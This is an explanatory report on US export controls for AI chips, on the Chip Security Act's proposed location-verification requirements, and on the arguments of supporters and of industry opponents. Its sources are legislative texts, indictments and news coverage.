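# AI chip export controls and the demand for location verification and hardware-enabled governance

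## AI chips, export controls and what sellers can know after a sale

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running artificial intelligence models in data centres. The leading supplier is the American company Nvidia, whose products include the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell line. Its rival AMD sells the comparable MI325X. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China because it believes the computing power behind advanced models has military as well as commercial value. The government decides whether to grant a licence before a chip ships. After that, the chip works for years, and its owner can resell it, move it or rent it out, often without the seller or the regulator knowing.

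Moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow is usually called diversion, or smuggling when it is deliberate. Concern about diversion has led researchers to work on ways to check where chips are, hardware that shows tampering, and methods of accounting for how computing power is used. It has also prompted a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would require ways to detect diversion.

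### The chips and the firms that handle them

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that AI chips carry out enormous numbers of calculations at once. Only a few companies can manufacture them, and they depend on high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialised kind that is itself in short supply.

Even so, one chip is far too slow for the largest jobs. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. An H100 can perform about 10^15 of these a second at its peak. If a training run used 40 per cent of that capacity, a single H100 would need 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 800 years, to reach the European threshold. Ten thousand of them, wired together to exchange results quickly, would need about a month. Developers of leading models therefore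 buy chips by the thousand, and a smuggler who wants to supply such a developer has to move a lot of hardware. However, work on weapons of mass destruction may take only a modest amount of computing power, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

Nvidia designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to contractors, mostly in Taiwan. Avellar and Grunewald trace several routes from there to data centres. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Others buy through distributors and resellers, where the chips become harder to trace because a handful of large distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics) sell mostly to resellers, which are numerous, small and spread around the world. On the longest route, a chip changes hands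 four times before it reaches the data centre, whose owner may then rent the chip to somebody else.

### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. A licence under these regulations permits a particular transaction. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient (the "end user") and how the recipient intends to use the item (the "end use").

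AI chips and products containing them usually fall into one of two product classes. Class 3A090 covers chips above set performance levels, and 4A090 covers computers and electronic assemblies that contain such chips, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by putting the chip in a server first. The main measure is "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a total processing performance of about 16,000.

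The strictest destination controls apply to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also keeps lists of restricted end users, the best known of which is the Entity List, and requires a licence for some end uses, including weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

The rules still apply after the first shipment out of America. A re-export, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, can need its own licence, and so can an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to chips made abroad with American technology, such as processors from a Taiwanese factory. A reseller in Singapore who has never been to America can still break American law by sending a controlled server on to Shenzhen. Enforcing the law against that reseller is harder. BIS can impose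 civil penalties by itself, but a criminal case needs an indictment and then an extradition, and tracing the goods through a foreign company's books generally needs a foreign government's help.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It controlled advanced chips, the computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China that had slower connections to other chips, which put them outside the limits. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule and dropped the test of connection speed. From 17 November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even those outside China. According to the legal note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered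 Entities* (2026), BIS restated this requirement on 31 May 2026 because a later rule had been introduced and then withdrawn, leaving it unclear whether the requirement still applied.

That later rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have sorted all countries into tiers for licensing AI chips, and it added a control on the weights of some advanced models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to the trade-law note *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*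 (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, dates the formal repeal to 19 November 2026. The rule that repealed it also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

Policy towards China itself had loosened by then. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", refusing them unless the applicant could show a strong reason for approval. It now reviews them case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a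 second.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. The application must list any remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other named places.

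The easing applies only to direct exports from the United States to China. An application to ship H200s from California to Shanghai gets a case-by-case review. Applications to ship the same chips to Shanghai from a warehouse in Singapore, or to sell them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese firm may therefore find it easier to get an H200 lawfully in China than abroad.

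Under the new policy, the US government approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Even so, Nvidia stopped shipping licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H100 and H200, to China after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the third quarter, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. These lawful sales complicate efforts to catch diversion. A chip found in Shanghai may be there legally, so finding it proves a violation only if somebody has a record of which chips were licensed.

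### One shipment, a year apart

In an invented example, an American server builder sells 250 servers with eight AI chips in each, 2,000 chips in all, to a reseller in Singapore in December 2026. The reseller's customer is a data-centre company in Malaysia. The builder needs a licence because the November 2026 rule added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require one (with an exclusion for American-owned buyers). By the time the servers arrive, the builder has the licence, the purchase order and invoice, a signed end-use statement, the air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipt.

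| | Day of sale | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | 2,000 serial numbers | The same list, with no sign of whether the servers are still in one piece |
| Their place | A delivery address in Malaysia, soon backed by tracking data and a receipt | The same address, last confirmed when the crates arrived |
| The user | The reseller and the data-centre company, both screened against the restricted lists | Unknown, if the company has resold the servers, changed owners or rented them out |
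| The use | A signed statement of purpose | The same statement |

The builder may learn more if the customer asks for repairs or agrees to send back data from the machines, but a customer with something to hide will do neither. The file can be wrong even on the first day, because documents can be forged and a shell company can hide the real buyer.

Under American law, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips. If there are warning signs, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, the seller must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid finding out. A seller that asked honest questions and got plausible answers has met the standard, even if the chips are later diverted.

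Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, relied on this distinction in December 2026. He told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In written testimony to the same hearing, he said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and he said the same of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under suspicion (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The two claims are compatible, but whether the second is true depends on what Nvidia had heard and when. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company to find out (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

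Inspectors visit customers' premises, but they need to know what they should find there. BIS's records show the total shipped to a customer over time, but not what is on site today, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Inspectors can also be deceived. In a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the conspirators shipped the real servers to China and then showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

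### Where, who and for what

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on someone being able to check who is using the chips and for what after a sale, and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing so. Avellar and Grunewald divide the missing information into three parts: where the chip is, who is using it, and what it is being used for.

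A seller that knows where its chips are may still not know who is using them or for what purpose. If the 2,000 chips stay in Malaysia but the data-centre company rents them over the internet to a laboratory in Beijing, a location check would find nothing wrong. If the tenant is instead a Malaysian university with no links to any restricted body, an identity check would not detect that the university was running a project with a forbidden military purpose.

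The questions also seem to get harder in that order. A chip's position is a physical fact. The identity of its user depends partly on company ownership, which lawyers can hide behind layers of holding companies, and finding out what the chip is used for may require access to the customer's work. Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of ten checking methods fit this pattern. They rate three of the six location methods highly effective, but none of the methods for checking users or uses above "medium". These ratings are the two researchers' judgements and are not based on tests.

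### What a chip can report about itself

Paperwork can go out of date and site visitors can be fooled, so the remaining source of evidence is the chip itself. Four technical terms come up in nearly every proposal to use chips this way.

Firmware is the low-level software, stored on a device, that starts the hardware and controls how other programs can use it. The manufacturer can update it after the sale, so it could add some new functions, such as a location check, without redesigning the chip.

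Telemetry is data that a machine sends out about its own operation, such as how busy it is and how much power it draws. The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, its memory traffic and its power use. Engineers added them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence if the chip's owner wants to deceive.

A secret key is a long random number stored in only one chip. The chip can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret key. A signature is harder to fake than a serial-number sticker, which anyone with a printer can make, because a forger would have to extract the key from the chip.

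In attestation, the chip uses its key to sign a statement of which chip it is and what software it runs. The checker first sends a new random number, which the chip must include in the statement, so that a recorded reply will not pass. The signature does not show where the chip is, and a chip still in its crate cannot reply.

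## The case for requiring location checks by law

The Chip Security Act would let a company export an AI chip only if someone can later check whether it has been diverted. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist. Their co-sponsors included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China. The eight original House sponsors were split evenly between the parties.

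Supporters outside Congress include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research non-profit, and writers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Firms that sell location tracking for chips also support a requirement. A law would bring them customers, so their claims about the price and accuracy of their products need independent confirmation.

### Why supporters want a law

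Supporters point out that after a sale, the regulator depends mostly on paperwork that the buyer supplies. Rules enforced this way restrain the companies that want to obey them, and a careful distributor who turns down a doubtful order may lose it to one who asks fewer questions. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy arm of a hawkish foreign-policy think tank, cited a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had smuggled Blackwell chips. Since Huang's admission to the Senate, supporters no longer have to prove that smuggling happens, though its scale is still disputed.

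They then argue that a check would deter smugglers. Suppose the Singapore reseller in the earlier example could make an extra $20 million by sending the 2,000 chips to China, or $10,000 a chip, but would lose $100 million in fines, goods and future business if caught. On these invented figures, diversion is profitable on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below 20 per cent. If the only risk is an occasional inspection or a tip-off, the chance may be far lower. A monthly check of every chip could be imperfect and still raise it above 20 per cent.

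A failed check would also make it harder for the American seller to deny "knowledge" of a diversion. If the seller's records show that 400 of the 2,000 chips stopped responding in March, it could hardly claim in April that it had no warning, and it would have a reason to refuse the reseller's next order. Most of the benefit would come from stopping later shipments, since the 400 chips might never be recovered.

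Supporters also expect the check to be cheap. Recent AI chips already have secret keys and firmware that the maker can update, which is most of what a chip needs to answer a timed challenge from a trusted server. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster that the tracking required by his bill was technically feasible, though the industry opposed the bill.

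The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, also produced low figures. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It expects the bill's mandate to cost private companies less than $214 million, the threshold above which a private-sector mandate counts as large. But the second estimate leaves out the main expense, which is what Nvidia would pay to build and run a checking system. The government has no obligation to grant export licences, so CBO did not treat the conditions attached to them as mandates. It counted only what companies that need no licence would spend to answer the Commerce Department's requests for information.

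The last argument is that location checks would allow more exports. Most buyers in Malaysia and Indonesia now need a licence, and an official who cannot tell whether chips will stay in Malaysia has to treat even honest buyers there with some suspicion. If data centres there could show every week that their chips were still in place, the official could approve larger orders and refuse only the buyers who failed the checks. The opening section of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) expresses the hope that checks would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, quicker shipments to partner countries.

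However, no version of the bill requires BIS to approve anything in return. Under the Senate text, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend looser controls for chips with approved mechanisms, with the first recommendations due two years after enactment. A June 2026 version shortens the deadline to 210 days, but they are still only recommendations. CBO expects BIS to deny more licences if the bill passes. BIS could also approve larger shipments, but whether trade increases depends on what officials decide later.

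The Trump administration endorsed part of the idea before Congress acted. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features on advanced AI chips to make sure the chips are not in countries of concern. The plan also promotes exports of American AI technology to allies, and location checks could serve both aims. The plan did not call for a legal requirement, but supporters of the bill have cited it as evidence that they and the White House want the same thing.

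### How a location requirement became a list of options

Cotton's text would have given the Secretary 180 days from enactment to require that every covered product be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms before export. The Secretary could choose any technique that was feasible when the Act became law, as long as it established where the chip was and was implemented on the chip or server.

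The requirement loosened unevenly over the following year. A draft substitute in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2025 already gave audits, certifications and timed signals as examples of a mechanism. In August 2025, Huizenga drafted an amendment to that year's defence bill, filed with the House, that still required location verification but gave the Secretary a year to impose it. It also replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by". The new wording arguably covers audits, which cannot be fitted to a chip.

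By March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, its central requirement no longer included location verification, which remained only as one of the listed methods. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the next defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 (Senate) | March 2026 (House committee) | June 2026 (offered for the defence bill) |
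|---|---|---|---|
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same as in March |
| Methods allowed | Any mechanism that verifies location | A list that includes audits, inventories, company statements and timed signals | A similar list, plus anything else the Secretary finds reliable |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
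| Limit on the requirement | Techniques must be feasible at enactment | The same, and only "to the maximum extent practicable" | Feasible techniques, and only as far as the Secretary's own recommendations go |

The June text defines a "chip security mechanism" as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure and gives four kinds of example. The first is a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's approved site. The second is a periodic attestation by an American-headquartered company, or by another body the Secretary trusts, that it can account for all the chips. Attestation here means a formal declaration, not the signed message from a chip described earlier. A company using this option must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The third is "ping-based location verification", in which a trusted landmark server times a chip's reply.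 The fourth is any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, decides which of these methods a given exporter must use. Requirements may vary by region and by company, and there is a sensible case for that. An American cloud company that runs its own building in Malaysia and keeps control of the chips until it scraps them poses a smaller risk than a new company that bought servers from a reseller. The Secretary could accept a declaration from the first company and require timed replies from the second company's chips. But the Secretary could also accept inventories from both, which would not require any chip to respond to a signal.

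The June 2026 text also narrows what a check must show. A check would only have to show that the chips had not gone to a destination of concern, which is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that the Secretary names. If the reseller moved the 2,000 chips from Malaysia to Thailand without permission, the move could still break the existing rules. A check under the May 2025 text should have revealed that move, but one under the June 2026 text would not have to.

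### Products, records and reports

The May 2025 text covered the two main classes of AI chips and computers, 3A090 and 4A090, along with related products that BIS marks with the suffix ".z". The June 2026 version still covers the main classes but applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. It also requires the Secretary to keep updating the definition so that it does not cover other products. Without the data-centre limit, the bill could have covered the most powerful gaming cards, because some exceed the performance thresholds.

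The requirement applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It does not apply to chips in the United States. Chips already abroad when the rule took effect would mostly be exempt until somebody lawfully resold or moved them. Separately, the Secretary may check the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of where each chip is and who is using it.

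The May 2025 text required only licence holders to supply information for this record. The June 2026 version lets the Secretary demand it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the product. Nvidia would therefore have to answer such a demand even when a server builder held the licence. A contract manufacturer that only fabricates chips would not have to provide the checking mechanism.

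The reporting rules have also changed. The May 2025 text required a licence holder to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the June 2026 text, the final rule "may" include a reporting duty, so the Secretary could leave it out. If the Secretary includes one, a company could have to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once the company has had reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. This would be stricter in one way, because the company could have to report a chip that had simply stopped responding, even without credible information that something was wrong.

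A violation of the Act would count as a violation of existing export control law and carry the same penalties. The June text also requires the proposed regulations to explain how checks can work in countries that restrict the movement of data. This could matter for some of the buyers supporters hope to reach.

### Kill switches and geofencing

Geofencing makes a chip stop working, or work less well, outside a permitted area. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia has campaigned against kill switches, back doors and spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in its fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill explicitly forbids them.

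The June 2026 wording is weaker. Under its "Rules of construction", nothing in the section may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. The Act therefore could not serve as an order to install a kill switch, but the clause does not ban kill switches or stop a chipmaker from building one voluntarily. Another rule preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export control law. The bill does not settle whether those powers would extend to a kill switch.

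Even so, the bill has moved a long way in the industry's direction. The May 2025 text would have required the Secretary to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips, which could include slowing or disabling them, and ways to verify workloads, meaning what kind of computing a chip is doing. The June 2026 version omits both studies. It also does not direct the Secretary to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, so a compulsory check would probably have to run on software or firmware.

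### Predictable inspections and long deadlines

Some supporters think the bill has become too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aim and admits to having no legal experience, objects to the word "periodic" in the clause on audits. Rehman argues that predictable inspections would give the customer time to hide or replace anything inspectors should not see, and wants visits to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections.

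The replica servers alleged in the Super Micro indictment support the complaint, but even a surprise inspection might not have exposed them if they were already on the racks. An inspector would also need to switch the machines on and get signed replies from the chips. The June text would allow the Secretary to require surprise inspections together with signed replies, but would not oblige the Secretary to do so.

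Rehman also considers the deadlines too long for such a fast-changing technology, and suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened them. The reason is a guess, but the bill's texts show the delay. If the President signed the June 2026 version in late December 2026, the Secretary's report to Congress would be due around July 2027, proposed regulations in September and the final rule in December. Under the May 2025 text, the Secretary would have had to impose the first requirement by June 2027.

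Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The June text requires the first assessment of possible improvements within two years of enactment, and the Secretary then has up to two more years to require them, so the requirement could come as late as the end of 2030. The May 2025 text allowed at most three years from enactment for its second round of mechanisms. It also required them if the Secretary found them appropriate, whereas under the June text the Secretary "may" require them.

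These dates are upper limits, and Rehman urges supporters to press the Commerce Department to act sooner. The June text also allows the Secretary to waive any requirement after finding that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rule. The Secretary must make all three findings and give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with supporting figures. An administration that disliked the requirement could therefore lawfully avoid it, though a waiver would take some work.

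### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. Bloomberg also reports that the Super Micro indictment a week earlier had given the bill new urgency.

Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of becoming law than a bill that needs its own vote in each chamber. In July, the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow 2026) described plans that month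 to fold the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills into the Senate's version. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called "negative content about China". By October, negotiators had to reconcile a text from the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compares the two.

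One companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict China's access to the foreign machines and parts needed to make advanced chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

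A measure under negotiation can still be left out of the final law. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. This time the last approval needed was from Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee. On 3 December 2026 he signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures and might release the defence package within days. As of 4 December the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The package still needed final votes in both chambers and the President's signature, and its wording could differ from the June text.

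## The case against a legal requirement

Most opponents of the Chip Security Act say they want smuggling stopped and object only to the means. The main opponents are two trade associations: the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies more broadly. Between them, critics argue that compulsory location checks would make chips less secure, put off foreign buyers and depend on an unproven technique. Some policy analysts add that BIS would catch more smugglers if it had more inspectors. The companies also have a financial interest, because a chipmaker earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or is smuggled to Shenzhen.

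### A way in for attackers

A remote location check needs software that accepts a message from outside the data centre, gets a signed reply from the chip and sends it back. An attacker could look for flaws in any part of that software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which criticised the bill in its original May 2025 form, worries about the effect on users who have nothing to do with smuggling. American government agencies, the armed forces and infrastructure operators use the same chips as foreign customers. Someone who found a flaw in the check might learn where those users' machines are or, at worst, shut them down, and the flaw could remain in older chips for years.

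Nvidia's best-known statement on the subject, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, attacks proposals for built-in controls that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale. It did not mention location checks, and it accepted monitoring software that customers choose to run. The bill's June 2026 text does not direct anyone to install a kill switch, so most of the statement does not apply to it.

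Both Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting the government decrypt them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption but shut the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes this as unauthorised access through the back door, which is nearly the opposite. Clipper therefore better supports a different objection, that people may find ways to evade a mandated control. It still shows how a government mandate can damage a product's reputation, since only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

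The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that a timed location check would have far less power than Clipper. The software would measure how long a signal takes to travel. It could not read the customer's data or slow the chip down, and it would use the secure channels that operators already use to manage their machines. The Action Fund also quotes Nvidia's own statement that software features "controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

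However, Nvidia's sentence began with the word "optional", which the Action Fund left out. If a voluntary check has a security flaw, the data centre can switch it off until the maker fixes it, but switching off a legally required check could look like diversion. The June text would help by giving companies reasonable time to investigate a failed check before they had to report it, but an operator might still hesitate to turn off a faulty one.

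A second risk is theft of location data, which could happen even if the software on the chip were perfect. Under the June text, the Commerce Department may keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it, although the Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. Anyone who stole that record could locate much of the world's AI computing power without attacking any chips.

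Neither Nvidia nor the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points to a real attack that used a location check on an AI chip. The Action Fund, for its part, cites no independent security test. New software does bring some risk, as the opponents say, but nobody has shown that a location check would add much to the risk from the management software that data centres already run.

### Distrust among foreign buyers

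The trade associations' second argument is that foreign customers will avoid chips that report, or seem to report, to Washington. Mike Flynn of ITI made this case in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, shortly before the House committee voted in March 2026. He considered foreign fears about American technology "unfounded" but thought they would affect sales anyway. He expected Chinese companies to advertise their products as "tracking-free" and some governments to accept slower chips to avoid American ones.

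Opponents often cite the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the regulator cited American experts' claims that the chips could track their users' locations or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation in August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published its statement in English and Chinese a week after the summons.

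CSIS treats the summons as an early example of the backlash that security features in chips can provoke. But no law required such a feature in the H20, and Nvidia said the chip had no back door. The Chip Security Act had been introduced two months earlier and was still in committee. The regulator was therefore reacting to a debate in Washington, or using it as a pretext. Beijing could repeat the accusation even if the bill failed, but passage would give it a real requirement to point to.

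No source, including CSIS, traces a lost sale to tracking, and H20 sales had other obstacles. The US government had restricted the chip until shortly before the summons, and Beijing was already investing heavily in Chinese chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, but that forecast has too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of one summons. The smuggling trade also suggests that some Chinese users want the chips badly enough to overlook the alleged back doors.

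The bill's critics worry more about buyers in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia than about China, which is not the main market at stake. Their evidence is mostly by analogy. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of American control over its software. But cost and a wish for independence also played a part, and losing access to software in wartime would hurt an air force more than having chips respond to a monthly signal would hurt a data centre.

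A buyer who rejects American chips also needs an alternative. In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described Huawei, the main Chinese rival, as still far behind in quality and scale. CSIS thinks that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel might benefit. That would take time, and a European chip made with American technology could fall under the same US rules.

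Supporters of the bill predict that it would instead increase sales. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), the two lead sponsors conceded that no tool is foolproof but said that checks would "open new markets". Six companies told congressional leaders in June 2026 that the bill would bring more sales and faster export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. These are also forecasts, and they depend on BIS approving more exports in return, which no version of the bill requires.

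### A technique that may not be ready

John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), raised the third objection in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* of 3 March 2026. He opposed blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms that he called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The statement is only a few sentences long and gives no technical reasons. Transformer reports that SIA, the lobby group TechNet and other associations had written to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to ask for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any law was passed.

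CSIS describes several technical objections from critics. AI chips have no internet connection of their own, and many data centres sit behind firewalls or are deliberately cut off from outside networks. The worldwide network of trusted servers that would send the signals does not yet exist. Critics also expect smugglers to fool the check with proxies or artificial delays, although an added delay can only make a chip look farther from the server than it is. Redesigning a chip takes two or three years, but the original bill allowed six months.

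Large cloud companies also rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that fails to reply may just be switched off, which could cause many false alarms. Suppose that American firms have exported a million chips, that smugglers have taken 1,000 of them to China, and that 2 per cent of the rest are off when the signal arrives. About 21,000 chips would fail to reply, and fewer than one in twenty of those would be in China. Repeating the check over several months would help, because most honest owners would eventually switch their chips back on, but somebody would still have to follow up the rest.

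The Action Fund replies to these objections that the industry wants the technique proved on a global scale before anyone may deploy it on that scale. In its fact sheet, it also cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and Nvidia's own description of software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop". It notes that the bill allows audits or a company's declaration for sites with no outside connection.

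According to Newsroom America, Foster said Nvidia went further in private, recalling its reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's later conduct fits what he said. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that the company had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

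Location checks are therefore hard to call infeasible, but they can still fairly be called untested against smugglers. A check that works for a cooperative customer may fail against a smuggler who controls the building and the network and wants to deceive it.

The cost does not look prohibitive either. CSIS cites estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, $12.5 million equals the revenue from 500 chips. CSIS also lists costs for audits, compliance procedures and coordination between legal, engineering and sales teams, but gives no figure for them.

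### Inspectors, penalties and informants

Both Flynn and CSIS would rather strengthen BIS. CSIS wants more investigators, better supply chain analysis and officers stationed in places smugglers ship through, such as Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. In April 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported concern about staff shortages in export control. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS had a budget of about $190 million and about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered both Southeast Asia and Australia.

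These officers carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a controlled product is where the buyer said it would be. One more officer could be enough to deter the invented Singapore reseller. The reseller would gain $20 million from diversion but risk losing $100 million, so diversion is profitable only while the chance of getting caught is below 20 per cent. Suppose one officer can visit 100 of the region's 400 sites each year, and half of all visits to a guilty site expose the fraud. The chance of getting caught is then 12.5 per cent, and a second officer would raise it to 25 per cent, enough to make diversion unprofitable.

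Heavier penalties could have the same effect. If the reseller stood to lose $200 million, a 10 per cent chance of getting caught would deter it, and one officer would be enough. American law already allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be $120 million if the 2,000 chips sold for $60 million. A criminal conviction can also bring 20 years in prison.

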